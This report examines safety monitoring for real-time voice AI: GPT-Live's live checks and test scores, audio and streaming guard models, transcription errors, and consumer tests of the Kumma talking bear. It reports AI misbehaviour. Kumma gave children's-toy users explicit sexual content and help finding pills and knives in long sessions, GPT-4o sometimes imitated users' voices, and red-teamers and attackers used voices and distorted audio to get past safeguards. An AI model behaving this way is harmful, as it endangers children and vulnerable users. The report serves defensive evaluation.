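OpenAI keeps two versions of the conversation. The server continually revises a provisional version, which the ChatGPT app displays. It also keeps a final record of what each side said, which OpenAI uses for analytics.

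Uberti and Malkani don't specify which version the safety checks use. A check that can interrupt GPT-Live mid-sentence presumably uses the provisional text, the audio, or both, because the final record could arrive too late. Later investigations probably use the final record.

Checking the provisional text, rather than waiting for the final message, reduces how much harmful speech the user hears. If GPT-Live speaks at 150 words a minute and a check takes one second, the user hears two or three more words when the check starts as soon as a harmful phrase appears in the provisional text. If the check must first wait three seconds for the server to finalise the message, the user hears about ten. OpenAI hasn't published the real timings, but a full-duplex model probably generates little speech ahead of what the user hears, so almost any delay lets the user hear more.

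#### When "yeah" sounds like agreement

GPT-Live shows that it is listening by saying things like "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user talks. According to Uberti and Malkani, a brief acknowledgement like this "should not necessarily become its own message", although a substantial interjection often should. Treating the two differently makes the transcript easier to read.

Suppose a user says, "So I should just stop taking my tablets", and GPT-Live says "yeah" to show that it is following. The user may take this as medical advice. If the server leaves the "yeah" out of the transcript or attaches it to a different remark, neither a guardrail nor a reviewer using that transcript will detect the problem. They would need the audio, or a transcript that includes every short response with its exact time.

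Long calls create another difference between what the model works from and what the two sides said. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's working memory, OpenAI's system condenses the earlier part, prepares a second copy of the model with the shortened history, and switches to that copy without interrupting the sound. The model's working memory may then no longer contain the original words, so an investigator needs the separate record.

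### What happens when a check finds something

In the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI says that its software checks both the user's words and the model's speech during the conversation. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can:

- steer the model towards a safer response
- interrupt the response
- play a spoken safety message
- provide support resources in text
- end the call, in higher-risk cases

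Steering is the mildest of these and suits a full-duplex model well. GPT-Live takes in information while it speaks, so the system can presumably redirect it without waiting for a new turn. The user might notice only a change of subject. On Roblox, by contrast, the software can warn a speaker but cannot change what that person says next.

On-screen messages are less reliable in a voice call because many people use ChatGPT Voice while commuting or doing something else with their hands, and may not look at the screen. A spoken message would reach them, but other people in the room could overhear it.

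Ending a call stops the model from saying anything worse, but it can also leave a distressed user alone. For conversations involving self-harm, OpenAI adapted its existing support to voice, including details of crisis helplines vetted by experts. It doesn't specify when the system would end such a conversation instead of continuing to offer support.

OpenAI is more specific about biological and chemical weapons. Automated monitors can interrupt and end a potentially harmful call, and the company can "degrade user experience for repeated abuse", though it doesn't explain what this involves. It also acts against individual users when it considers this necessary.

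#### Teenagers

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to respond to teenagers in ways that suit their age. Parents can use ChatGPT's parental controls to decide whether their teenager can use Voice. If a teenager's conversation shows signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent, OpenAI may notify a parent with a linked account.

Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* reports that the system "will notify the parent", but OpenAI said only that it may do so, in higher-risk situations. The alert also can't help a teenager whose parents haven't linked an account, or one whose parents are part of the problem.

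Without an alert, no one outside the conversation knows that something is wrong. How much an alert helps depends on how soon the parent sees it, and OpenAI's announcement gives no target for how quickly the company will send one.

#### Harm that builds up over weeks

A live check is poorly suited to detecting emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on the AI for comfort or company. "I'm always here if you want to talk" is harmless in most conversations, but it may be harmful if the AI says it every night to someone who has stopped calling their friends. A guardrail that checks one reply at a time can't distinguish these cases.

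OpenAI therefore planned to measure emotional reliance over a longer period after launch and to monitor it in real use. This approach fits the problem better, though OpenAI will find some patterns only after they have formed.

### Tests on real and synthetic speech

OpenAI ran two sets of safety tests comparing GPT-Live with the models behind its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI tested GPT-Live together with the text model it delegates to, as ChatGPT users would encounter them.

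The tests on real speech used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations to improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI confirmed that these people hadn't withdrawn permission or deleted the material, and took steps to remove personal information. It then transcribed the audio, generated a response and assessed whether the response was safe.

That description does not make clear whether the model received the recording or only its transcript. OpenAI's launch announcement calls these tests "audio-native", which suggests that the model received the audio. If it had received only text, the test would have missed the effects of tone and background noise.

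For the synthetic tests, OpenAI generated written prompts from its safety policies, focusing on difficult and borderline cases, and converted them into speech. This let it test requests that rarely occur in real conversations. Two topics, hate and gore, appear only in the synthetic results.

The table shows each predecessor's score followed by GPT-Live's. OpenAI doesn't define the scores, but 1.00 presumably means that every answer was judged safe.

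| Topic | GPT-Live-1, real speech | GPT-Live-1, synthetic | Mini, real speech | Mini, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
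| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | Not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | Not tested | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | Not tested | 0.80 → 0.96 |

On real speech, scores improved most for illicit behaviour. If the scores are shares of safe answers, GPT-Live-1 cut unsafe answers from 26 to 3 percent, and the mini version cut them from 40 to 6 percent. Scores for self-harm also improved in both versions.

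These numbers don't show how often ChatGPT gives unsafe answers in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts. It built the real-speech tests around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not yet responded well.

That choice probably exaggerates the improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 10 percent of prompts badly, but their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester collects 100 prompts that the old model got wrong, the new model will get about 90 of them right and look far better. OpenAI's selection can't have been that extreme, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.96 on two topics, but it would have pushed the results in the same direction.

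#### The fall in emotional reliance

GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 0.88, which means the share of poor answers rose from 12 to 18 percent. The drop is more worrying because the test was biased against the predecessor: OpenAI had chosen recordings that the older model found hard.

OpenAI says that neither this fall nor the mini version's fall on sexual content, from 0.97 to 0.95, is statistically significant. In other words, differences of this size could plausibly have arisen by chance. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but the claim itself suggests a rough upper limit. By the usual standard, a difference between two scores, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is significant when:

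|*p*₁ − *p*₂| > 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of prompts given to each model. For scores of 0.88 and 0.82, the difference becomes significant at about 270 prompts. OpenAI therefore probably used fewer, although the published scores are rounded, so the limit could be anywhere from about 200 to 390. The formula also treats the two sets of answers as independent. If OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt, the limit would probably be lower.

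With 200 prompts, the true change could be anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of one. The test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-Live-1 got worse, but it gives little reassurance that the model didn't. OpenAI has plenty of voice conversations to draw on for a larger test, which could settle the question.

The synthetic test gave the opposite result, with GPT-Live-1 scoring 0.91 on emotional reliance and its predecessor 0.72. OpenAI explains such differences by saying that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories, and include persistent attempts to steer the model towards unsafe answers. It adds that failures on real speech can be "subtler and less severe, but still important".

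This explanation is especially convincing for emotional reliance. The model can learn to decline when a synthetic user asks it to be their only friend, but a real user who has talked with it for 40 minutes about a bad week may never make such a clear request.

Delegation may also have contributed. GPT-Live is more likely to pass a chemistry question to the text model than a remark about feeling lonely, so it may handle more of an emotional conversation itself. However, this remains a guess, because its self-harm score improved on real speech and OpenAI doesn't separate the results by whether GPT-Live delegated.

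#### What testers tried

OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave, in several languages. They began with a version that had no safety training and did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. The live checks were off throughout, so the exercise tested the model's own behaviour.

The testers tried childlike voices, impersonation, scams, distorted audio and requests to identify a speaker. The early rounds of testing led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice cloning needed less work because the model already followed the rules. This looks like an improvement on GPT-4o, which had occasionally imitated its users' voices in testing.

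OpenAI says the later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust, but it doesn't publish the testers' success rates. Emotional reliance was among OpenAI's priorities, but both versions of GPT-Live still scored lowest on it with real speech.

### The missing figures

The scores measure how GPT-Live answers, but OpenAI published no equivalent results for the checks meant to catch a bad answer. The system card doesn't give detection latency, recall, the rate of false interruptions or the number of calls the system ended. It also doesn't break down the results by language, although OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Live is less fluent in some languages.

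As with people who talk a lot on Roblox, longer calls bring more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags harmless speech with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* checks is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

Suppose GPT-Live speaks for five minutes of a ten-minute call and a guardrail checks every seven seconds of its speech. That makes about 43 checks. The table shows how many harmless calls would have at least one false alarm.

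| False-positive rate per check | Harmless calls affected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 351 |
| 0.1% | 42 |
| 0.01% | 4 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent might be acceptable if each false alarm only changed the subject slightly. It would be intolerable if each one ended the call, because about one harmless conversation in 24 would end early. Checking the user's speech as well, or each new version of the provisional transcript, would add more chances for error. In practice, errors also cluster, as on Roblox, so some people could lose far more calls than average.

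OpenAI could measure some of this. It says it uses the same monitoring and review systems for GPT-Live as for its text models, which allow it to measure how common abuse is. It could have reviewers label a random sample of interrupted calls and publish the share that were rightly interrupted.

Uberti and Malkani describe a silent test that OpenAI ran before launching GPT-Live. OpenAI sent a small but growing share of real voice sessions to both the old model and GPT-Live, but users heard only the old model. The test revealed problems such as overloaded servers, delays for people far from a data centre, and faults that appeared only in long calls.

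A silent test like this could also measure how often the checks would have flagged users' harmless remarks, without cutting anyone off. It would work less well for GPT-Live's own speech, because the users were responding to the old model and GPT-Live's side of the conversation would soon have stopped making sense.

### GPT-Live-1.1

The July scores don't cover the newest version, GPT-Live-1.1. OpenAI released it to Plus and Pro subscribers on October 15 and to developers on November 19, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety publications, lists a separate system card for that version.

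The new version recognises speech more accurately, keeps a more consistent voice when it switches languages, and handles letters and numbers better. More accurate recognition should help any guardrail that reads the user's transcript, but it doesn't mean the model's answers are safer. An update can also change how a model handles emotional conversations, even when its makers were mainly trying to improve pronunciation.

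OpenAI also added a standby mode for developers. After 5 to 60 seconds of silence, the model stops processing until somebody speaks, but the call stays connected. 自由時報 presents this as a way to save money, since standby costs $0.02 a minute instead of $0.05.

If any speech can restart the model from standby, a caller who puts down the phone and talks to someone else in the room could restart it by accident, a familiar problem with smart speakers. GPT-Live is supposed to handle background conversation better than older models, but a company that uses standby should test this case and tell callers that the line is still open.

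### What developers receive

OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-Live-1 on September 10, 2026, through an API, which lets other companies build on the model. Yelp, for example, uses it to answer calls to restaurants. A company that builds on the model becomes responsible for much of the oversight.

OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't describe any of the interventions available in ChatGPT, such as spoken safety messages or automatic endings for dangerous calls, so developers can't assume that these come with the model. The announcement does mention transcripts of both sides of the conversation and built-in turn detection, which let developers use guardrails designed for separate messages.

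Developers can also choose which model handles delegated work, including one from another company. The July safety scores apply to GPT-Live paired with OpenAI's models. A clinic that pairs GPT-Live with a different text model will need to run its own tests, because that model's safety training will shape the answers patients hear.

If the clinic chooses an OpenAI model, it should get some protection on delegated questions. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, introduced with GPT-5, that are meant to stop users from getting hazardous information. These classifiers wouldn't necessarily cover what GPT-Live says on its own.

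OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier to each user's activity. *Safety best practices* suggests scrambling a username or email address into a code, so that OpenAI can recognise a repeat offender without learning who it is. OpenAI can then act against one abusive user with less risk of disrupting service for the developer's whole company.

The identifier suits an app with accounts better than a telephone line. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests using a code for the session. If a restaurant creates a new code for every call, someone who abuses the system ten times will look like ten different callers. The identifier also helps only with misuse by callers, so it doesn't help detect a voice agent that gives a well-behaved caller dangerous advice.

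OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* tells developers to track the transcript, the audio that has played and the progress of delegated work separately. Suppose GPT-Live is answering a restaurant's phone and begins to warn a caller that a dish contains peanuts, but the caller interrupts. The transcript may contain the whole warning even though the caller heard only half of it. If the restaurant kept only the transcript, it would wrongly conclude that it had warned the caller.

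Limiting what an agent can do provides a different kind of protection. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live to Codex, its programming agent, gives the agent read-only access to the files, so a user can ask about the code aloud and a misheard request can't change it.

ChatGPT Voice can now take more actions. In July, OpenAI judged the cybersecurity risk from GPT-Live to be low partly because the model couldn't run code and had little access to tools except through other models. It promised to reassess before adding more. By August 3, users of ChatGPT's desktop app could control their computers by voice, according to Uberti and Malkani. If that control still runs through other models, the original reasoning may hold, but a mistaken command can now affect a user's files.

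## Guard models for audio and for unfinished answers: what tests show

A guardrail that checks only a transcript can't tell a child's voice from an adult's. If it runs while the AI is still answering, it also has to judge unfinished sentences. Researchers have built guard models, which are AI models trained to judge whether content is safe, for both problems, but most address only one.

### AudioGuard

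The most complete attempt to judge sound and words together is AudioGuard, which three researchers at the University of Illinois released in April 2026. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, started from the published rules of more than 20 platforms, including Discord, Zoom and Twitch, and drew up a list of risks:

- harmful sounds without words, such as gunfire, screams or sexual noises
- imitations of a public figure's voice
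- dangerous combinations of voice and subject, such as a child's voice with sexual content
- violations in the words themselves, in 17 languages

AudioGuard can check what users say and what an AI says back. Its two parts run in parallel. SoundGuard works directly on the audio and scores each cue it covers from 0 to 1, including a child's voice, several kinds of harmful sound and the voices of more than 6,000 public figures. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and passes the transcript to a small language model called TextGuard, which labels it as safe or puts it in one of 15 risk categories.

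The operator then writes rules that combine the scores. One rule might block a recording if the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content are both at least 0.5. A recording that scores 0.1 for a child's voice and 0.7 for sexual content, probably an adult talking about sex, would pass on a platform that allows such talk. The operator can change a rule without retraining either part. AudioGuard's average accuracy on its own test depended heavily on the thresholds. It was 86.6 percent with every threshold at 0.5, but 35.8 percent at 0.1 and 40.4 percent at 0.9.

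#### The test and its results

The test set, AudioSafetyBench, has 13,535 English recordings, plus translations. Kang and colleagues generated much of the speech with synthetic and cloned voices. They also included harmless recordings that a guard model might wrongly flag, such as news reports and sirens from films. Three people checked the recordings, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. That makes the labels reliable but leaves out the borderline cases that moderators find hardest.

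The table compares AudioGuard with two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio, which the researchers prompted to act as safety judges. In the first row, an answer counts as correct only if the model gets both the voice and the content right.

| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, voice and content together | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Speech, content only | 93.6% | 93.4% | 84.6% |
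| Harmful sounds without speech | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |

Gemini 3 judged the content almost exactly as well as AudioGuard, so its low combined score comes from its judgments of the voices. The test put it at a disadvantage there, because each general model had to name any celebrity it recognised, in an exact format, whereas SoundGuard had a fixed list of public figures to choose from. A commercial model that declines to identify people by voice would fail this test even if it detected the danger.

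Some of the published figures also contradict each other. In the part of the test named after ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, AudioGuard scores 89.0 percent for getting both sound and content right but only 79.0 percent for sound alone. The two figures can't both be correct if they describe the same recordings and the same measure. The advantage on voices is so large that it is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

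Kang and colleagues don't report how a transcript-only guardrail would do on the combined test. Its score would mean little, because they had removed unsafe recordings that an ordinary transcript check flagged. The test therefore shows that some harmful audio gets past transcript checks, but it doesn't measure how much of the harmful audio on a real service would.

AudioGuard took an average of 1.42 seconds per recording on one graphics processor. Gemini 3 took 3.25 seconds and GPT-Audio 2.54, although those times include sending the audio over the internet. A person speaking at 150 words a minute says three or four more words in 1.42 seconds, and timing starts only once the recording is complete. Background noise lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on the combined test by about four points.

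TextGuard is less accurate in languages other than English. Kang and colleagues trained it on English alone and measured its F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. It scored 86 in English, 69 in Spanish, 58 in Arabic and 56 in Hindi. The same language model did worse without the training, but an operator working in Arabic or Hindi would still need to train TextGuard further.

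The list also includes only public figures, so if a fraudster clones the voice of somebody's mother, the cloned voice matches nobody on it. Adding private individuals would mean collecting their voiceprints, and Kang and colleagues call for more study of how this kind of detection affects privacy and fairness.

### Harm in the tone of voice

AudioGuard looks for particular voices and sounds, but a speaker can also make harmless words threatening or sexual by how they say them. Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,561 English clips to study this in *Beyond Content*. In 6,728 of them, only the delivery is harmful, so a text filter would find nothing harmful even in a perfect transcript.

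General audio models did badly at detecting harmful delivery. GPT-4o Audio correctly judged whether a clip's delivery was harmful 71.5 percent of the time, but a program that always answered "harmless" would do about as well, because the delivery is harmless in about 71.5 percent of the whole collection. On F1, which gives no credit for always answering "harmless", GPT-4o Audio scored 0.3 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.6. ToxiAlert, a classifier that Ba and colleagues trained for the purpose, scored 83.3. Both general models are old, and newer ones may do better.

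ToxiAlert also had an advantage. The researchers made 12,816 of the clips by having a speech synthesiser read harmless sentences in the voices of characters chosen to sound menacing, seductive and so on, and ToxiAlert may have partly learned to recognise those characters. On a separate collection, its lead over GPT-4o Audio shrank to three points, 72.3 percent against 69.2, but the labels there depend on words alone. How well it detects a harmful tone in real conversation is still unknown. Some of its categories, such as sarcasm, wouldn't justify a penalty on most services.

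*ToxicTone* (2025) reports a similar result for Mandarin, where models that combined words with sound and emotion clearly beat text-only models. Roblox's engineers had encountered the same limit of text when they trained their voice classifier on labels made from transcripts.

Attackers can also exploit the audio itself to get past a model's safeguards, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists several recent benchmarks that test for this.

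### Wrong words and invented words

Even when the harm is in the words, the guard needs an accurate transcript. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment dates from 2020. Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognisers had an average word error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, as *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) recounts. Recognition has since become much more accurate. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine recognisers on Americans reading the same sentences. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5 percent for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. The gap in percentage points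 is much smaller than in 2020, but the ratio is larger, at about three to one. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine systems.

Those error rates compound when a guard needs several words in a row. If errors were independent, the best recogniser would get every word of a five-word threat right 87 percent of the time for a white speaker and 64 percent of the time for a Black speaker. A good text filter can tolerate some wrong words, so the difference in detection would be smaller, but the guard would still miss more threats from Black speakers or misread more of their innocent remarks.

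Newer systems don't reliably close such gaps. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Using the worst accent gives a larger gap than averaging across accents would, but a company with customers everywhere will have some who speak that way.

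By contrast, *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that two speech models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed six accents about equally well, with error rates between 5.8 and 9.1 percent. But the voices were synthetic, and a synthetic Indian accent may be easier to transcribe than a real person's.

#### Sentences nobody said

Recognisers also add words that weren't spoken. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3, the recogniser inside AudioGuard, added nearly ten words for every hundred spoken in Indian-accented speech, compared with about one in American speech. Most of the additions were repeated phrases or small grammatical words, but some changed the meaning. For example, a speaker's remark about growing sea monkeys came out as a suggestion to "go and see what happens".

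Whisper, a speech recognition model, can also invent words when no one is speaking. A 2024 study by another team led by Koenecke found invented phrases in about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts, and 38 percent of these were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper-large-v3 on audio with no speech. The model wrote words for 62 percent of silent clips, 90 percent of clips of everyday sounds and 97 percent of music clips.

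Other recognisers also do this, though apparently less often. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), the newer systems Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR produced text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise. The recordings differ from Zolkepli's, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

If a speech recogniser invents a threat, a guardrail may warn somebody or cut off their call when they were only listening to the radio. The simplest remedy is to run a speech detector first and transcribe only the audio it identifies as speech. Retraining the recogniser is riskier because it may then miss real speech. One version of Whisper trained to write nothing when nobody is speaking wrote words for only 9 percent of the everyday sounds, but it recovered just 41 percent of phrases people had spoken, compared with 70 percent for Whisper-large-v3. Zolkepli avoided much of this loss by training on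 both audio without speech and synthetic speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The resulting model recovered 83 percent of spoken phrases and wrote words for 2 percent of silent clips, but it still wrote words for 48 percent of real recordings without voices.

Accent errors mostly affect checks on the user, since a speech-to-speech model usually supplies the text of its own replies.

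### Judging an answer before it ends

AudioGuard and ToxiAlert judge complete clips. The guards that judge unfinished answers come from text chatbots, which display their replies word by word. Their developers tested the three described here only on text, so everything below about speech is an inference from those results.

#### Qwen3Guard-Stream: every token

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that reads an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it rates the answer so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. It stays fast because it doesn't have to reread the earlier text each time. To avoid reacting to a single odd word, it raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial.

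To train it, the team had to find where each unsafe answer became unsafe. Software cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a larger model judged whether the text up to that point was already unsafe on its own. The team used the first token that met both conditions. The larger model's check matters because language models can continue a harmless opening with unsafe text.

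People then marked the sentence in which each of 813 answers first became unsafe or controversial. Qwen3Guard-Stream first flagged the answer in that sentence about 86 percent of the time. Otherwise it flagged the answer earlier, later or not at all. It did worse on answers that included a model's written reasoning, catching the problem within 128 tokens about 67 percent of the time, but a voice user normally wouldn't hear that reasoning.

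Judging answers before they were complete reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Across the team's benchmarks, the streaming guard scored about two points lower on average than Qwen3Guard-Gen, a related model that judges the complete answer.

#### SentGuard: every sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning. Its guard collects tokens until punctuation marks the end of a sentence or clause, then judges everything up to that point. The user sees each piece only after it passes. The chatbot writes the next piece while the guard checks the current one, so the checks rarely delay the answer. In a simulation with pieces of about ten tokens, each check took 36 milliseconds. At most generation speeds, the checks added a total of 36 milliseconds to a 160-token answer, compared with 576 milliseconds if the chatbot had paused for every check.

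Yu and colleagues compared several guards on five benchmarks. The table averages their results. The last column gives the share of harmless answers that a guard flagged at any point.

| Guard | Unsafe answers caught within one sentence | Within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 80.1% | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 55.0% | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 69.7% | 77.9% | 18.5% |
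| GPT-5.5 | 54.2% | 66.3% | 17.8% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen is accurate on complete answers, but here it flagged twice as many harmless ones as its streaming version did. This suggests that a guard needs training on unfinished text before it can judge such text. SentGuard's results support that conclusion. When the researchers trained it only on complete answers, the share of harmful answers it caught within two sentences fell from 89 to 61 percent on one benchmark.

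However, the measure makes a hasty guard look better than it is, because it counts sentences from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins. If an answer turns dangerous in its fourth sentence and a guard flags the first, that counts as an early success. The researchers also created one of the five benchmarks.

A false-alarm rate of 7.4 percent per answer would be far too high for a voice service that ended a call at every alarm. Over 20 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79 percent. The rate should be much lower in real conversations, since the benchmarks contain many answers on sensitive subjects.

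Speech creates a timing problem that text doesn't, because ten tokens are seven or eight words, or about three seconds of talk. A model that generates speech much faster than the audio plays could hold back its first sentence without a long silence, but a full-duplex model would probably have to stay silent for about three seconds. Yu and colleagues add that speech has no explicit sentence boundaries, so a spoken version would need another way to divide it.

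#### FreoStream: guessing what comes next

Guard models that stop an answer at a suspicious word raise many false alarms on sensitive subjects. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that blocks an answer about preventing overdoses when it reaches the word "overdose".

FreoStream first checks an answer with the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. If that model flags the answer, a second model predicts an outline of the rest, reasons about the answer as a whole and classifies it independently. The answer continues in the meantime, and FreoStream blocks it only if both models classify it as unsafe.

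The researchers tested it on answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to harmless but sensitive questions, and on attempts to trick the two models into giving harmful answers.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream, smallest version | FreoStream |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, GPT-4o | 28.4% | 7.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, DeepSeek-R1 | 19.4% | 9.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | 17.2% | 12.5% |
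| Attacks that succeeded, DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | 6.4% |

The prediction step accounts for the fall in refusals. Without it, the GPT-4o figure went back up to 28.7 percent. The improvement against attacks came from a separate change to how the researchers trained the first model.

Wang and colleagues measured speed as total running time, which was close to the original guard's. That measure doesn't show how much more of a harmful answer a voice user would hear while the second model runs.

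Prediction can also make a guard stricter. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, which forecasts whether an answer is likely to become harmful so that it can intervene before any violation appears. It caught more unsafe answers in time than a comparable guard that looks for the point where an answer becomes unsafe. But a wrong forecast would stop an answer that contained no violation.

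### One sentence under three checks

A voice assistant might say, "Searching for how to overdose should bring up a helpline before anything else." The first five words sound alarming, but the rest makes the sentence harmless. At 150 words a minute, the assistant finishes the word "overdose" after 2.0 seconds and the whole sentence after 5.2.

A second sentence of the same length could begin with the same six words but go on to something dangerous. The table is based on the assumptions that the assistant generates speech only as fast as it talks, each word is one token, FreoStream's second model takes one second and predicts correctly, and the token-level guard reacts to "overdose" and the word after it.

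| Guard | Decision after | Harmless sentence | Heard of the dangerous sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 2.4 seconds | Cut off by mistake | 6 words |
| FreoStream | 3.4 seconds | Continues | 8 words |
| SentGuard, audio not held back | 5.2 seconds | Continues | All 13 words |
| SentGuard, audio held back | 5.2 seconds | Starts 5.2 seconds late | Nothing |

A model that generates speech at four times playback speed would produce all 13 words in 1.3 seconds. SentGuard could then judge the complete sentence before the user heard the word "overdose", so the operator wouldn't have to choose between an early decision and an accurate one.

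## Talking toys and companion chatbots: harm with no bystander to report it

A guard model protects people only if the company selling the product installs one. By late 2025, toy makers were selling stuffed animals and small robots that held open-ended conversations with young children, and buyers couldn't tell what safety checks the toys had. A consumer group exposed the faults in one of them, a teddy bear called Kumma, by buying it and talking to it.

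### The Kumma tests

FoloToy, a Singapore-based company, sold a talking bear called Kumma for $99, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model. The user holds down a button in the bear's paw to speak. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They also tested the Miko 3, a small robot with a screen, and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of that name. A fourth toy couldn't stay online long enough to test.

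Adult researchers held all the conversations with the toys. They set the user's age to five on Grok and the Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in sessions lasting ten minutes to an hour.

| | Kumma | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects it helped to locate | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Plastic bags | Matches, plastic bags |
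| Adult subjects in long sessions | Discussed many sexual topics explicitly | Kept refusing | Couldn't sustain a conversation beyond a few prompts |
| What parents could see afterwards | Nothing | Full transcripts, kept for 90 days | A summary that understated the time spent |

In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give some information and then change the subject. When a researcher asked about cocaine, for example, the bear called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun.

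These safeguards failed in longer sessions. One conversation began with a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date. A researcher then introduced a sexual term, and Kumma explained it, gave examples and asked which the user would enjoy. In other sessions, the bear brought up explicit scenarios that nobody had mentioned.

OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, when it said its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". A separate guardrail that judges each answer individually shouldn't weaken in the same way, because it doesn't depend on the talking model's behaviour. The Miko 3 avoided the problem more crudely, by forgetting almost everything between prompts.

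The tests show what Kumma could say to a child, but not how often it would. The toys gave different answers to the same question on different occasions, and the researchers didn't report how many conversations went wrong. Murray and colleagues also accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, and in the most explicit session the researcher was persistent.

### Back on sale in the same month

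Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that build children's products on its models. OpenAI cited its policies, which require those companies to keep minors safe, and said it monitored its services for violations. It also confirmed that nobody under 13 may use its models.

PIRG published its findings on November 13. Within a week, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI's own monitoring may have already picked up the problem, but it hadn't led to a suspension.

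FoloToy told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products and was auditing their safety. But AFP later checked the company's website and found Kumma still available for $99, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

FoloToy restarted sales before the end of November, after a roughly week-long audit, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. It was unclear which model the bear now used. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's customer portal, while Gizmodo found a statement on the company's website that its toys ran on GPT-4o.

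A safety test of a talking toy covers only the model the toy was running at the time. When PIRG's researchers switched Kumma from GPT-4o to a model from the French company Mistral, the toy gave them especially detailed instructions for lighting a match. A toy maker that changes models after an audit needs to test the toy again.

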